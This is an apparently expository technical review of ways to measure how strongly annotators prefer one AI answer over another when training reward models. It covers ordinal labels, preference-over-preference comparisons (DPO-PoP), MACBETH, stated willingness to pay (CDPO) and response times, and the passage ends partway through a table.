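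A model can therefore reach the same accuracy when the category names no longer match what annotators meant, because the ordered-logit formula doesn't use the names. If annotators started to use "much better" for any difference above 2 instead of 3, the fitted threshold would move to 2 and the margins could stay the same. "Much better" doesn't correspond to a fixed difference, so a developer can't reuse one dataset's thresholds on another just because both use the same words.

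The test doesn't cover an annotator who always exaggerates, although Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts "systematic". If all annotators exaggerated equally, the thresholds could adjust for it. If only some did, a single set of thresholds would be wrong for everyone.

### Predicting a distribution over scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies ordered categories to the reward itself instead of to the labels. In its ordinal probabilistic reward model, a language model is prompted to score one answer from 1 to 9. The probabilities it assigns to the nine digits as the next token are rescaled to add up to one, giving a distribution over scores. The reward is the mean of that distribution.

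Suppose one answer scores 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another scores 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their rewards are 7.1 and 5.9, so the margin is 1.2 points. The probability that the first answer scores strictly higher is

$$0.2\times0.3 + 0.5\times0.8 + 0.3\times1 = 0.76.$$

Training on binary labels increases this probability for each chosen answer. Shifting probability toward higher scores for the chosen answer, or toward lower scores for the rejected one, never reduces it. The paper presents this as an advantage because it separates the two answers clearly, but it is a drawback for recovering margins. A flexible enough model could give every chosen answer a 9 and every rejected answer a 1, making every margin 8. The scale keeps margins finite, but one binary label per pair still provides no direct information about their relative size.

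A second training method, Region Flooding Tuning, adds that information. It uses labels that rate each answer as good (scores of 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). If the loss only confined probability to the score ranges that match the labels, training would not separate the answers further within those ranges. The method therefore widens the permitted combinations of scores, so that raising the chosen answer's score or lowering the rejected answer's score still reduces the loss.

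The researchers set these boundaries by hand. They also tried a scale from 0 to 9 with uneven regions, and the average accuracy over four benchmarks changed from 73.9% to 73.8%. As with the shifted labels, the boundaries hardly affect accuracy, so this result doesn't show which ones give the right margins.

The distributional loss improves accuracy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing it with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. Taking the most probable score instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because so many pairs then tied. The quality levels raised accuracy on some benchmarks and lowered it on others, perhaps because GPT-4o had assigned most of the levels. In a role-playing task where human experts assigned the levels, using them raised the overall score from 68.1% to 70.2%. A weighted Bradley-Terry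 loss based on the same levels reached 67.9%.

The scores also became easier to interpret. On 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, the model with quality levels mostly scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This helps a developer who wants to reject bad answers. But it also means that most margins between good and bad answers fall in the range 4 to 8, whether the bad answer is useless or dangerous.

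### Annotators with different thresholds

Both methods assume that all annotators share one set of boundaries. Suppose one annotator has boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a more reserved annotator has them at 1, 3 and 6. Both perceive a difference of 2 with the same noise, but the first calls it "much better" 27% of the time and the reserved one only 2%. A developer who interpreted the reserved annotator's labels using the first annotator's boundaries would estimate a margin of about 1, half the true value. If the reserved annotator labelled all the poems, the developer would underestimate every margin between them.

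HelpSteer3 shows how hard it is to detect this from the labels alone. Judgements on general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" in each direction, while those on multilingual prompts cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different company, may have been more reserved, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

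Each explanation has a counterexample. Scale AI supplied the annotators who made the strong judgements, but it also supplied those for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels cluster around zero. The code and multilingual prompts both came from ShareGPT, but the code labels show the stronger pattern. High thresholds for strong labels and small differences between responses both produce mild labels, and the reliable way to distinguish these causes is to have both groups of annotators judge the same pairs.

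*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes models in which people agree on the value of each item but have their own thresholds, which can depend on their characteristics. HelpSteer3 had over 6,400 annotators and three to five judgements per pair, or roughly 20 to 30 judgements per annotator, which is very little data for estimating three thresholds each. It would take less data to fit one number per annotator that stretches or shrinks a common set of thresholds, or to fit one set of thresholds per company.

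Some annotators are also less careful than others. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan, 2013) fits a model that estimates each annotator's expertise and each item's difficulty. On two datasets of search-result ratings, the model did as well as or better than existing methods, and it was more robust to annotators who answer at random than the mean, median or majority vote. The model accounts for some annotators being noisier than others, but a careful annotator can still be reserved in their ratings.

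In contrast, Liu and colleagues' "wisdom of the crowd" model assumes that labels are right on average whatever scale annotators use, so it cannot account for annotators who, as a group, consistently understate their preferences.

All of these corrections need the individual judgements, which HelpSteer2's combined labels don't include. Combining the labels also changes what the thresholds mean. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, so a zero means that annotators disagreed, as when two slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. The learned boundaries of the "tie" category therefore show when averaged judgements cancel out, not how small a difference must be for a person to see none. Fitting the individual labels, with a single threshold at zero between the two directions, would avoid this.

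### Differences within a category

Even perfectly estimated thresholds give only the limits of a category. If two pairs have true differences of 1.6 and 2.9 and annotators label each one "better" once, the loss pulls both predicted differences towards 2.25. The reward model can separate the pairs only by learning from similar pairs, some of which annotators labelled "slightly better" or "much better".

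The same applies above the highest threshold, where the stakes are usually greatest. With that threshold at 3, the share $p$ of similar pairs labelled "much better" implies a difference of

$$d = 3 + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If annotators choose "much better" for 60% of pairs in which one answer quotes the wrong price, the estimated difference is 3.4. If they choose it for 95% of pairs in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose, the estimate is 5.9. These estimates assume that the reward model groups the pairs correctly and that the differences within each group are about equal. If all the dosage pairs are labelled "much better", the labels show only that the difference is probably well above 3, and the penalty, the length of training and the model's other examples determine the margin.

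## Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Annotators may choose "much better" both for a pair in which one answer quotes the wrong price and for a pair in which one answer recommends a lethal dose. The two labels are then identical, but anyone who sees the pairs side by side can tell which preference is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues call this judgement a preference-over-preference label. If A is better than B and C is better than D, choosing A over B as the stronger preference means that

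$$r(A)-r(B) > r(C)-r(D).$$

The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem give identical binary labels but would disagree about which of two preferences is stronger, so one label recording which is stronger distinguishes the developers.

### From yes-or-no answers to a number

Each label gives only an inequality, but a well-chosen series of them can narrow down an answer's value. Suppose the worst answer to a prompt is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and a developer wants to know the value of answer X in between. The developer asks whether the step from the worst answer to X is larger than the step from X to the best. A yes means $r(X) > 1-r(X)$, so X is worth more than ½.

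The next question needs a reference answer worth exactly ½, one that the annotator places halfway between the worst and best answers. Comparing the step from this reference to X with the step from X to the best answer shows whether X is worth more than ¾. The table continues the search for an X whose true value is 0.7.

| References below and above X | Step up to X | Step up from X | Larger step | Remaining range for X |
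|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Up to X | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Up from X | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Up to X | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 and 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.05 | Up to X | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to less than 0.001. The annotator never gives a number. The same search works for the strength of a preference if the developer has reference pairs with known differences. If a preference is stronger than every reference, the developer can add a pair with a larger difference, so the method has no top category.

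In a search like this, one mistake by the annotator sends every later question to the wrong half of the range. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering all ten questions correctly. The later questions are also harder, because the two steps become nearly equal. Comparing preferences may be noisier than comparing answers. If an annotator misjudges every answer by an independent random amount, a choice between two answers contains two of these errors and a comparison of two separate preferences contains four, so the total error in the comparison of preferences has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large.

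### What a complete ordering determines

In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) worked out when an ordering of differences is enough to assign numbers to items. They start with a set of items, a ranking of the items, and a ranking of the differences between them. Most of their eleven axioms describe properties expected of lengths on a line, such as that two larger steps joined end to end make a larger total. Others require the set to contain an item exactly halfway between any two, and require that any difference can be divided into a finite number of equal steps smaller than any other given difference.

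If the axioms hold, there is a function $u$ that reproduces both rankings, so that

$$|u(x)-u(y)| \le |u(z)-u(w)|$$

exactly when the difference between $x$ and $y$ is no greater than the difference between $z$ and $w$. Any other function that does this has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a>0$, so only the scale and the origin remain free. To prove this, Suppes and Winet take one difference as the unit, halve it repeatedly, and count how many of the resulting pieces fit into each other difference. Smaller pieces give a more exact count. Kaufmann and colleagues, who rank comparisons using indirect signals of strength, also note that such rankings identify utility up to a linear transformation under reasonable assumptions.

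Suppes and Winet wanted ways to observe these comparisons in people's choices. In one proposed experiment, a housewife who has been given a toaster and a waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice shows which trade is the larger improvement. This assumes that the appliances don't affect each other's value. They also describe a version with gambles, in which someone who prefers an even chance of A or D to an even chance of B or C shows that $r(A)+r(D) > r(B)+r(C)$. This rearranges to the inequality for a preference-over-preference label. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) identify Suppes's main departure from the view that utility only ranks options as his use of utility to represent differences in preference, with choices still providing the evidence for it.

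A developer could adapt the appliance experiment by telling annotators that a model gives bad answers to two prompts and that they can replace only one of the answers. The annotators would then directly choose which improvement matters more.

Unless all its items are equally good, a finite dataset cannot satisfy the axioms, because every midpoint creates two new gaps that need midpoints of their own. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that six appliances are too few and expect larger sets to come closer. With a finite set, the labels give only bounds on the items' values. Suppose four answers to a prompt are worth 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and an annotator ranks all six differences between them without error. With the best fixed at 1 and the worst at 0, the ranking shows only that the second-best is worth between 0.67 and 1 and the third-best between 0 and 0.5. The gap between the second-best and third-best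 is 2.5 times the gap between the best and second-best, but any ratio above 1 would fit the ranking.

Datasets with only one pair per prompt give even less information, because pairs from separate prompts share no responses. The labels therefore cannot show that one difference is as large as two others combined. For example, three preferences with strengths of 0.1, 1 and 5 have the same ranking as three with strengths of 0.1, 4.9 and 5. Any further information about size has to come from how the reward model generalises between pairs.

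### A shared unit across prompts

Comparing preferences on different prompts helps to put the rewards for those prompts on a shared scale. In the earlier example with two models, dividing the rewards on the medical prompt by 1,000 would change no binary label. But it would reverse a preference-over-preference label, because the medical improvement would fall from 100 to 0.1, below the spelling improvement's 0.2.

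The offset for each prompt still cancels, so an annotator only has to decide whether the gap in quality between two poems is larger than the gap between two programs, not whether a poem is better than a program.

The order of the preferences may still not settle which model is better. The medical improvement beats each of Model B's two spelling improvements, but it would do so even if it were worth only 0.3. Model B would then be better, because its two improvements total 0.4. To tell which model is better, the developer needs a reference pair whose difference equals both spelling improvements together, or an annotator who can weigh one improvement against two.

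### MACBETH

Decision analysts use a related method, MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), to help people put numbers on their options. Its designers created it partly to avoid asking people to compare two pairs of options. According to *A new approach (MACBETH) to the problem of constructing a cardinal value* (1995), researchers in psychology and decision analysis often criticised bisection for requiring such comparisons.

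With MACBETH, a person looks at one pair of options at a time and describes the difference in attractiveness in words. PPI's *What is MACBETH?* lists seven categories: no difference, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme. Differences between pairs are compared only in the calculation. If someone calls A's advantage over B "strong" and B's advantage over C "weak", the gap between the scores for A and B must be larger than the gap between those for B and C.

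Bana e Costa and Vansnick use a chain of four linear programs to find numbers that fit the judgements and to reveal possible inconsistencies. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and calls A's advantage over B "strong", could not consistently call A's advantage over C "moderate", because the gap between A and C includes the gap between A and B.

Consistent judgements can still fit many sets of numbers. If A's advantage over C is "very strong", A, B and C could be worth 4, 1 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. The calculation needs a rule for selecting one set, so the result depends partly on that rule. MACBETH's designers intend its output as a basis for discussion with the person who made the judgements, but developers can hardly have that discussion for each of thousands of labels.

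MACBETH is a precedent for calculating margins from an ordering of differences, but its questions are closer to graded labels. It also shows that graded labels already imply many preference-over-preference labels, since every "much better" pair should have a larger gap than every "slightly better" one.

### The weaker preference as a floor

Chittepu and colleagues use preference-over-preference labels to set margin terms in DPO. Let $d_s$ be the model's current gap in implicit reward for the stronger preference, and $d_w$ its gap for the weaker one. The basic loss is

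$$-\log\sigma\big(d_s-\mathrm{sg}[d_w]\big).$$

This loss has the same form as Llama 2's, but its margin term is the model's current gap on the weaker preference instead of a number set by hand. If the gap is 1 on the medical pair and 0.8 on the spelling pair, the medical pair gets a margin term of 0.8. This raises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the medical gap from 0.27, its value without a margin term, to 0.45. If the spelling gap were 3, the model would be scoring the weaker preference as the stronger one, and the gradient would be 0.88.

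The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat $d_w$ as a fixed number, so each example directly changes only the stronger preference's gap. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by shrinking the weaker preference's gap, even to the point of preferring the misspelt answer.

This version of the loss was unstable because the margin terms had no upper limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip them to between 0 and 10. If the model has the weaker pair in the wrong order, its negative gap becomes a margin term of 0, which gives the plain loss. They also calculate the margin terms from a second copy of the model, whose parameters move slowly towards the current ones, so that the floors don't change abruptly. The final loss, which they call DPO-PoP, is

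$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(d_s-\mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(\hat d_w)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat d_w$ is the slow copy's gap for the weaker preference.

The loss pushes the stronger preference's gap above that floor but doesn't determine how far above. As with any margin term, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Suppose three preferences have true strengths of 0.1, 1 and 5, and a model can set their gaps independently, starting from zero. Training covers all three comparisons equally often, and the slow copy keeps up with the model. The weakest preference is never the stronger one in a comparison, so its gap stays at 0. When the middle preference's gap reaches 5, the strongest preference's gap is about 9.3.

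The gaps of 0, 5 and 9.3 are almost evenly spaced, although the true strengths are not. The loss has reduced the strengths to something close to a ranking. A real model can do better by learning from similar pairs, but the loss itself provides no other information about spacing.

### Random and iterative sampling

The version of UltraFeedback that Chittepu and colleagues used has about 60,000 preferences, which can be paired for comparison in 1.8 billion ways. They used only $k=2$ comparisons per preference, or 120,000 in total. Putting 60,000 preferences in order would take roughly 870,000 yes-or-no answers even if every answer were correct, so the model has to infer most of the order.

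They tested two ways of choosing the comparisons. Random sampling draws two preferences at random and labels the stronger one. Iterative sampling takes each preference in turn and pairs it with $k$ weaker ones. Because the loss directly trains only the stronger preference, the sampling method affects how often each preference appears in training. The table gives the expected numbers for $k=2$, assuming every pair of preferences is available for comparison.

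| Preference | Times trained, random sampling | Times trained, iterative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than nearly all others | 4 | 2 |
| Stronger than half of the others | 2 | 2 |
| Stronger than 10% of the others | 0.4 | 2 |

As Chittepu and colleagues point out, random sampling therefore works partly like Wang and colleagues' weighted loss, which also gives strong preferences more influence.

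Iterative sampling would be expensive with human annotators. To find two weaker partners for a preference that is stronger than only 10% of the others, a developer would need about 20 labels. The average across 60,000 preferences is about 23 labels each, or 1.4 million in total. Labels that found the partner to be stronger would be wasted unless the developer had another use for them, whereas random sampling uses every label.

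### Results with labels built from scores

In the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues built the labels from UltraFeedback's scores. They labelled the preference with the larger score gap as stronger and left out comparisons in which the two gaps differed by less than one point. They then discarded the scores and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the labels. The table shows averages over six runs. Win rates are against plain DPO, measured with UltraRM, a reward model from the UltraFeedback project.

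| Method | Spearman correlation with score gaps | Pearson correlation | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.300 ± 0.004 | 0.294 ± 0.004 | 71.2 ± 0.2% | – |
| DPO, score gap as margin term | 0.345 ± 0.003 | 0.343 ± 0.003 | 71.9 ± 0.3% | 61.3 ± 1.2% |
| DPO, score gap as weight | 0.345 ± 0.003 | 0.338 ± 0.004 | 72.1 ± 0.2% | 53.7 ± 0.6% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 0.369 ± 0.001 | 0.364 ± 0.002 | 71.1 ± 0.2% | 62.4 ± 1.1% |
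| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 0.366 ± 0.001 | 0.245 ± 0.002 | 80.0 ± 0.4% | 57.8 ± 0.9% |

Chittepu and colleagues call the ± figures confidence intervals in the text but standard deviations in the checklist at the end. Under either definition, random sampling clearly beats the baselines on correlation, but its 1.1-point lead in win rate over DPO with the score gaps could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate after adjusting for answer length was 14.2 ± 1.1%, compared with 12.4 ± 0.7% for the same baseline. On RewardBench, it scored 78.9 ± 0.3% and the baseline scored 77.5 ± 0.3%. Results were similar with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where the win rates were 63% and 59%.

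Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 8 points over the best baseline, but it produced worse answers than random sampling. Most of its gain in accuracy came from weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. Accuracy counts a correct choice between two nearly equal answers the same as avoiding a dangerous one, so a model can become worse overall while its accuracy rises. The Pearson correlation between the model's margins and the score gaps was 0.245, even lower than plain DPO's. The model had learned roughly which preferences were stronger, but its margins were less proportional to the gaps.

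Chittepu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a bound on the error rate of a linear reward model trained with margin terms $m_i$. The bound grows with $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/m_i^2}$, so small margin terms loosen it, and iterative sampling trains more often on weak preferences. However, a looser bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate. The theorem also requires every margin term to be positive, but clipping allows a margin term of 0, which makes the bound infinite.

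Chittepu and colleagues also reversed between 10% and 50% of the preference-over-preference labels at random, and the accuracy of iterative sampling rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as the labels got noisier. When half of the labels are reversed, every label is random, and the original scores affect only which preferences appear together. The high accuracy therefore can't depend on learning correctly which preference in each comparison is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from overfitting to weak preferences. However, the correlations fell under both sampling methods as noise increased, so the labels do help the model to order preferences by strength.

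### How much comes from additional training

With $k=2$, the DPO-PoP models trained on twice as many examples as the baselines. An experiment on a subset of 7,500 preferences roughly indicates how much the extra examples matter.

| Method | Training examples | Spearman correlation | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, score gap as margin term | 7,500 | 0.21 | 60% |
| DPO-PoP, random, $k=1$ | 7,500 | 0.26 | 57% |
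| DPO-PoP, random, $k=2$ | 15,000 | 0.26 | 71% |
| DPO-PoP, random, $k=8$ | 60,000 | 0.25 | 77% |
| DPO-PoP, random, $k=16$ | 120,000 | 0.24 | 72% |

With equal numbers of examples, DPO-PoP had the higher correlation but the lower win rate. Doubling $k$ then added 14 points to the win rate, through either the new labels or the additional training steps. The advantage in correlation didn't depend on longer training. But correlation also didn't improve with more labels, although sixteen times as much evidence should improve an estimate of preference strength. This may be because repeated training on the same 7,500 pairs causes overfitting, as it would with binary labels.

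### Labels from GPT-4.1-mini

Chittepu and colleagues also tested labels that didn't come from scores. They drew 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback, paired them at random with $k=2$, and asked GPT-4.1-mini which preference in each pair was stronger. In the revised version of the paper, the resulting model had a win rate of 62.2% against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for the best baseline. The first version reported 65% and 58%, without error bars.

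Accuracy did not improve in either version. In the first version it was 63%, the same as for plain DPO and one point below DPO weighted by the score gaps. The Spearman correlation with the score gaps was 0.165, compared with 0.143 for plain DPO and 0.171 for weighted DPO. So the answers improved without a better estimate of the gaps between UltraFeedback's scores, though GPT-4.1-mini may judge strength differently from the models that gave those scores.

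Its instructions may also have directed it to judge something other than how much better an answer was. They describe a preference as stronger if there is a large discrepancy between the answers, "meaning the chosen response is clearly better". An answer that only corrects a spelling mistake is clearly better, but the improvement is small. The instructions give a similarly ambiguous example, in which a user asks for a poem about dogs and one answer is about cats. They treat this preference as stronger than one between a correct reply to a silly question and a reply that calls the question invalid. The poem about cats is an obvious error, but it can still do little harm.

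### Whether the labels are better than ratings

The best argument for preference-over-preference labels is that they don't depend on how annotators use a scale. Annotators with different thresholds can still agree that a medical error matters more than a spelling mistake. The same person judges both preferences, so a general tendency to exaggerate or understate has no effect. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the task therefore requires less precision than giving scores, citing Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results on best-worst scaling.

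That evidence concerns best-worst scaling, in which people compare items directly, whereas here they have to judge two differences and compare those. MACBETH's designers saw such comparisons as a problem to avoid. Chittepu and colleagues used no human annotators, so their experiments can't show whether people find this task easier or answer more consistently.

The main experiments also cannot show that the labels contain better information than ratings, because the researchers calculated every label from ratings. Turning two score gaps into a single "larger" or "smaller" can only remove information. When DPO-PoP beats the DPO baseline that uses the score gaps, the cause must be how the two methods use the information. One difference is the unit of the margin. The baseline turns a gap of 3 rating points into a margin term of 3 in implicit reward, whether or not that size is sensible, while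 DPO-PoP takes its margin terms from the model's own rewards. A fairer baseline would tune the number of reward units per rating point.

The reference scores also came from AI models, so a high correlation would show agreement with those models' ratings, not necessarily with people's. The correlations are low in any case. A Pearson correlation of 0.364 means that a straight-line fit to the model's margins explains only about 13% of the variation in the score gaps, an improvement on 9% for plain DPO.

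A direct test would have the same people grade the strength of their preference in each of a set of pairs and also judge which of two preferences is stronger, with equal time for each task. Developers could then check which labels better predicted a separate measure of strength and how often people contradicted themselves when they repeated each task.

Annotation time matters because each preference-over-preference label involves two prompts and four answers. If annotators read everything afresh for each label, they must read 480,000 answers to provide 120,000 labels. Rating both answers in all 60,000 pairs requires reading only 120,000 answers. The gap would be smaller if annotators ranked several preferences at once, because someone who ranks five preferences by strength reads ten answers and provides ten comparisons.

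Developers could also combine the formats. If annotators use four grades equally often, two random preferences have different grades 75% of the time, and the grades already indicate which is stronger. Comparing preferences adds most when the grades are the same, especially when both are "much better". A developer could ask annotators to rank only the preferences graded "much better", which would put the lethal dose above the wrong price without requiring comparisons between spelling mistakes.

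## Willingness to pay, annotator agreement and response time as measures of strength

To compare the strength of two preferences, an annotator has to read four answers, and the label still gives only an order. Annotators could instead state the size of a preference in money, a unit they use every day. Developers can also look for evidence of strength without asking annotators for it, such as how many of them agree and how quickly they choose.

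### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum have annotators pick the better answer and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For example, when a user asked about common data structures, one answer listed and explained them, while the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The recorded amount was 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", both answers were accurate and the amount was 0.13.

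If $w_i$ is the payment for replacing answer $y_i$ with $y_i'$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2.$$

Training moves the gap towards the payment from either side. If the payment is 3, the loss is 4 at a gap of 1 or 5 and zero at a gap of 3. Payments therefore set a finite target for the gap, unlike binary labels and margin terms. They also have no top category, so an annotator can enter 300 as easily as 3. But a few extreme payments have a large influence. If three annotators would pay 2, 2 and 20 for the same replacement, the best-fitting gap is 8, which is far from all three payments.

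Whitfill and Slocum also use the same loss with DPO's implicit reward in place of $r$, and call this version Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO). They prove that if the data include a payment for every pair of answers to every prompt, maximising the fitted reward selects the feasible model that the developer most prefers. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the labels record the size of each preference as well as its direction.

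The proof assumes that money has constant value, so an improvement worth \$5 is worth as much as five improvements worth \$1 each. This is reasonable for small sums, but for large ones, an annotator who takes the question literally can't offer more than they own, which would make the largest differences look too small. The proof also treats the payments as the developer's valuations. An annotator reading a stranger's question about drug doses may offer little for a correct answer that they don't need.

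### One unit for several annotators

A dollar matters less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes no decision, but the theorem requires the same constant for every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each annotator a separate constant, and each training pair has only one annotator, so the constant varies between prompts.

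As with ratings, this distorts the margins if some annotators saw more varied pairs than others. Suppose one annotator mostly judged pairs of medical answers, where the differences had a standard deviation of 10, and another mostly judged style, where they had a standard deviation of 1. After the division, medical improvements count for a tenth of what they should relative to style. Developers could avoid this by having every annotator price the same hundred pairs and using those prices to set the constants.

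### What training on payments achieved

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, who priced over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers also tried asking how large each improvement was relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some of the values are not in money. The annotators reported anecdotally that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. Their labels agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs.

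One test measured how closely the margins of models trained with CDPO and DPO matched payments held out of training. CDPO's mean squared error was 56% lower than DPO's, but this measure favours CDPO, which trains on squared error. If a model's margins varied as much as the payments but were unrelated to them, setting every margin to 0 would halve its squared error. So if DPO's margins varied that much, shrinking them could cut the error by up to half without adding any information about strength. The 56% reduction is slightly larger than that, but a correlation between margins and payments would be clearer evidence.

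In a second test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could label each prompt, state their payments and then say directly which model they preferred as a whole. Here, DPO in effect picks the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO picks the one with the larger total payment.

CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that annotators were indifferent in 12 of these, where either choice counted as correct. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that the amounts people say they would pay show which improvements matter more to them. But the annotators had just priced all three prompts, and some may have chosen a model by adding up their own figures.

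Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which a reward model supplied the exact margin for every pair. CDPO scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large margins. They conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if this meant getting only a tenth as many labels. However, the simulation left out the noise in human payments, which is large.

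The gains were much smaller when they trained a language model on the human payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

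CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on important differences. But these results have no error bars, and both models favoured the preferred answer only about half the time. Changing $\beta$ had a larger effect than changing the labels. With $\beta=0.25$, CDPO and DPO both had an unweighted score of 34%, but with $\beta=0.01$, CDPO scored 65%.

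### Nobody actually paid

Annotators who don't have to pay may state prices they wouldn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum reply that stated and actual payments are usually similar, citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which examined 83 observations from 28 studies. The median stated payment was 1.35 times the actual one, though in some studies the ratio was far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate their payments by a factor of two.

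Exaggeration distorts the comparison between improvements when it depends on what the person is paying for. Exaggeration by a constant factor only changes the unit. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical. If the same pattern holds for AI answers, annotators will overstate what they would pay for a nicer answer and understate what they would pay to avoid a harmful one. Suppose they would really pay 2 for better style and 10 to avoid a dangerous error, but they say 2.7 and 8. The second improvement then appears about three times as valuable as the first, instead of five times.

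Hypothetical prices may also depend on irrelevant numbers. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that price anchors (figures people see before they decide) affect hypothetical decisions but not real ones. An annotator who enters hundreds of prices in a row sees many such figures.

Asking directly for a price, as Whitfill and Slocum do, at least seems better than inferring it from other questions. Schmidt and Bijmolt's (2020) meta-analysis, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, compared the two approaches. According to IfM's summary, *Quick but not dirty*, indirect methods overstated actual valuations by 10 percentage points more than direct ones did.

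Developers could make some of the payments real by giving annotators a small budget to spend on better answers to their own questions, which would also ensure that the annotators cared about the answers. With a few hundred real payments, developers could check whether the exaggeration in stated willingness to pay differs between types of prompt.

### What response time could add

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies to pairs of AI answers. While the annotator thinks, evidence accumulates as

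$$S(\tau) = \big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the annotator began to decide and $B$ is random noise. The annotator chooses $y_1$ if $S$ reaches $+\tfrac12$ first and $y_0$ if it reaches $-\tfrac12$ first. A larger reward difference moves the evidence towards the better answer faster, so the decision is both quicker and more reliable.

In this model, the probability of choosing $y_1$ is exactly $\sigma(d)$, the Bradley-Terry formula, where $d$ is the reward difference. Response time provides a second equation, because the average value of $S$ at the moment of decision equals $d$ times the average decision time. If five annotators all choose $y_1$, the margin estimated from their choices alone is infinite. If they took 0.12 time units on average, the estimate using response time is $0.5/0.12$, or about 4.2.

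With $n$ labels and an average decision time $\bar T$, the standard error of the margin is about $1/\sqrt{n\bar T}$. The table shows how many labels on one pair would give a standard error of 0.2.

| Reward difference | Choice rate | Average decision time | Labels needed, choices only | Labels needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | about 110 | about 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 | about 240 | about 130 |
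| 4 | 98% | 0.12 | about 1,400 | about 210 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 | about 75,000 | about 400 |

Response times add much information when preferences are strong but almost none when they are weak. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times complement choices when preferences are strong. They could therefore help measure the very large differences that binary labels can't.

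These figures assume that response time measures only the decision. In practice it also includes reading time, and people differ in speed and caution. Kaufmann and colleagues add that fatigue, boredom and pay affect response times, and that people sometimes think longest about options they value highly but find hard to choose between. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes losses that prevent small errors in the estimated response-time model from biasing the rewards. These losses wouldn't help if the recorded times mostly reflected the length of the answers.

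### Ranking comparisons by an indirect signal

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that a faster choice means a stronger preference within a suitable group of comparisons. It doesn't specify how response time depends on the reward difference. The comparisons in a group might all come from one annotator, so that differences in speed between annotators don't matter. Developers can replace response time with any other signal that ranks the preferences in a group by strength.

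Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an anchor at the end, with a fixed score of zero. Each comparison's score is the reward model's current margin for the preferred answer. The table gives Kaufmann and colleagues' example of four comparisons from one group, with illustrative margins.

| Item | Preferred answer | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
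| Comparison 1 | $a_1$ over $b_1$ | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| Comparison 2 | $a_2$ over $b_2$ | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
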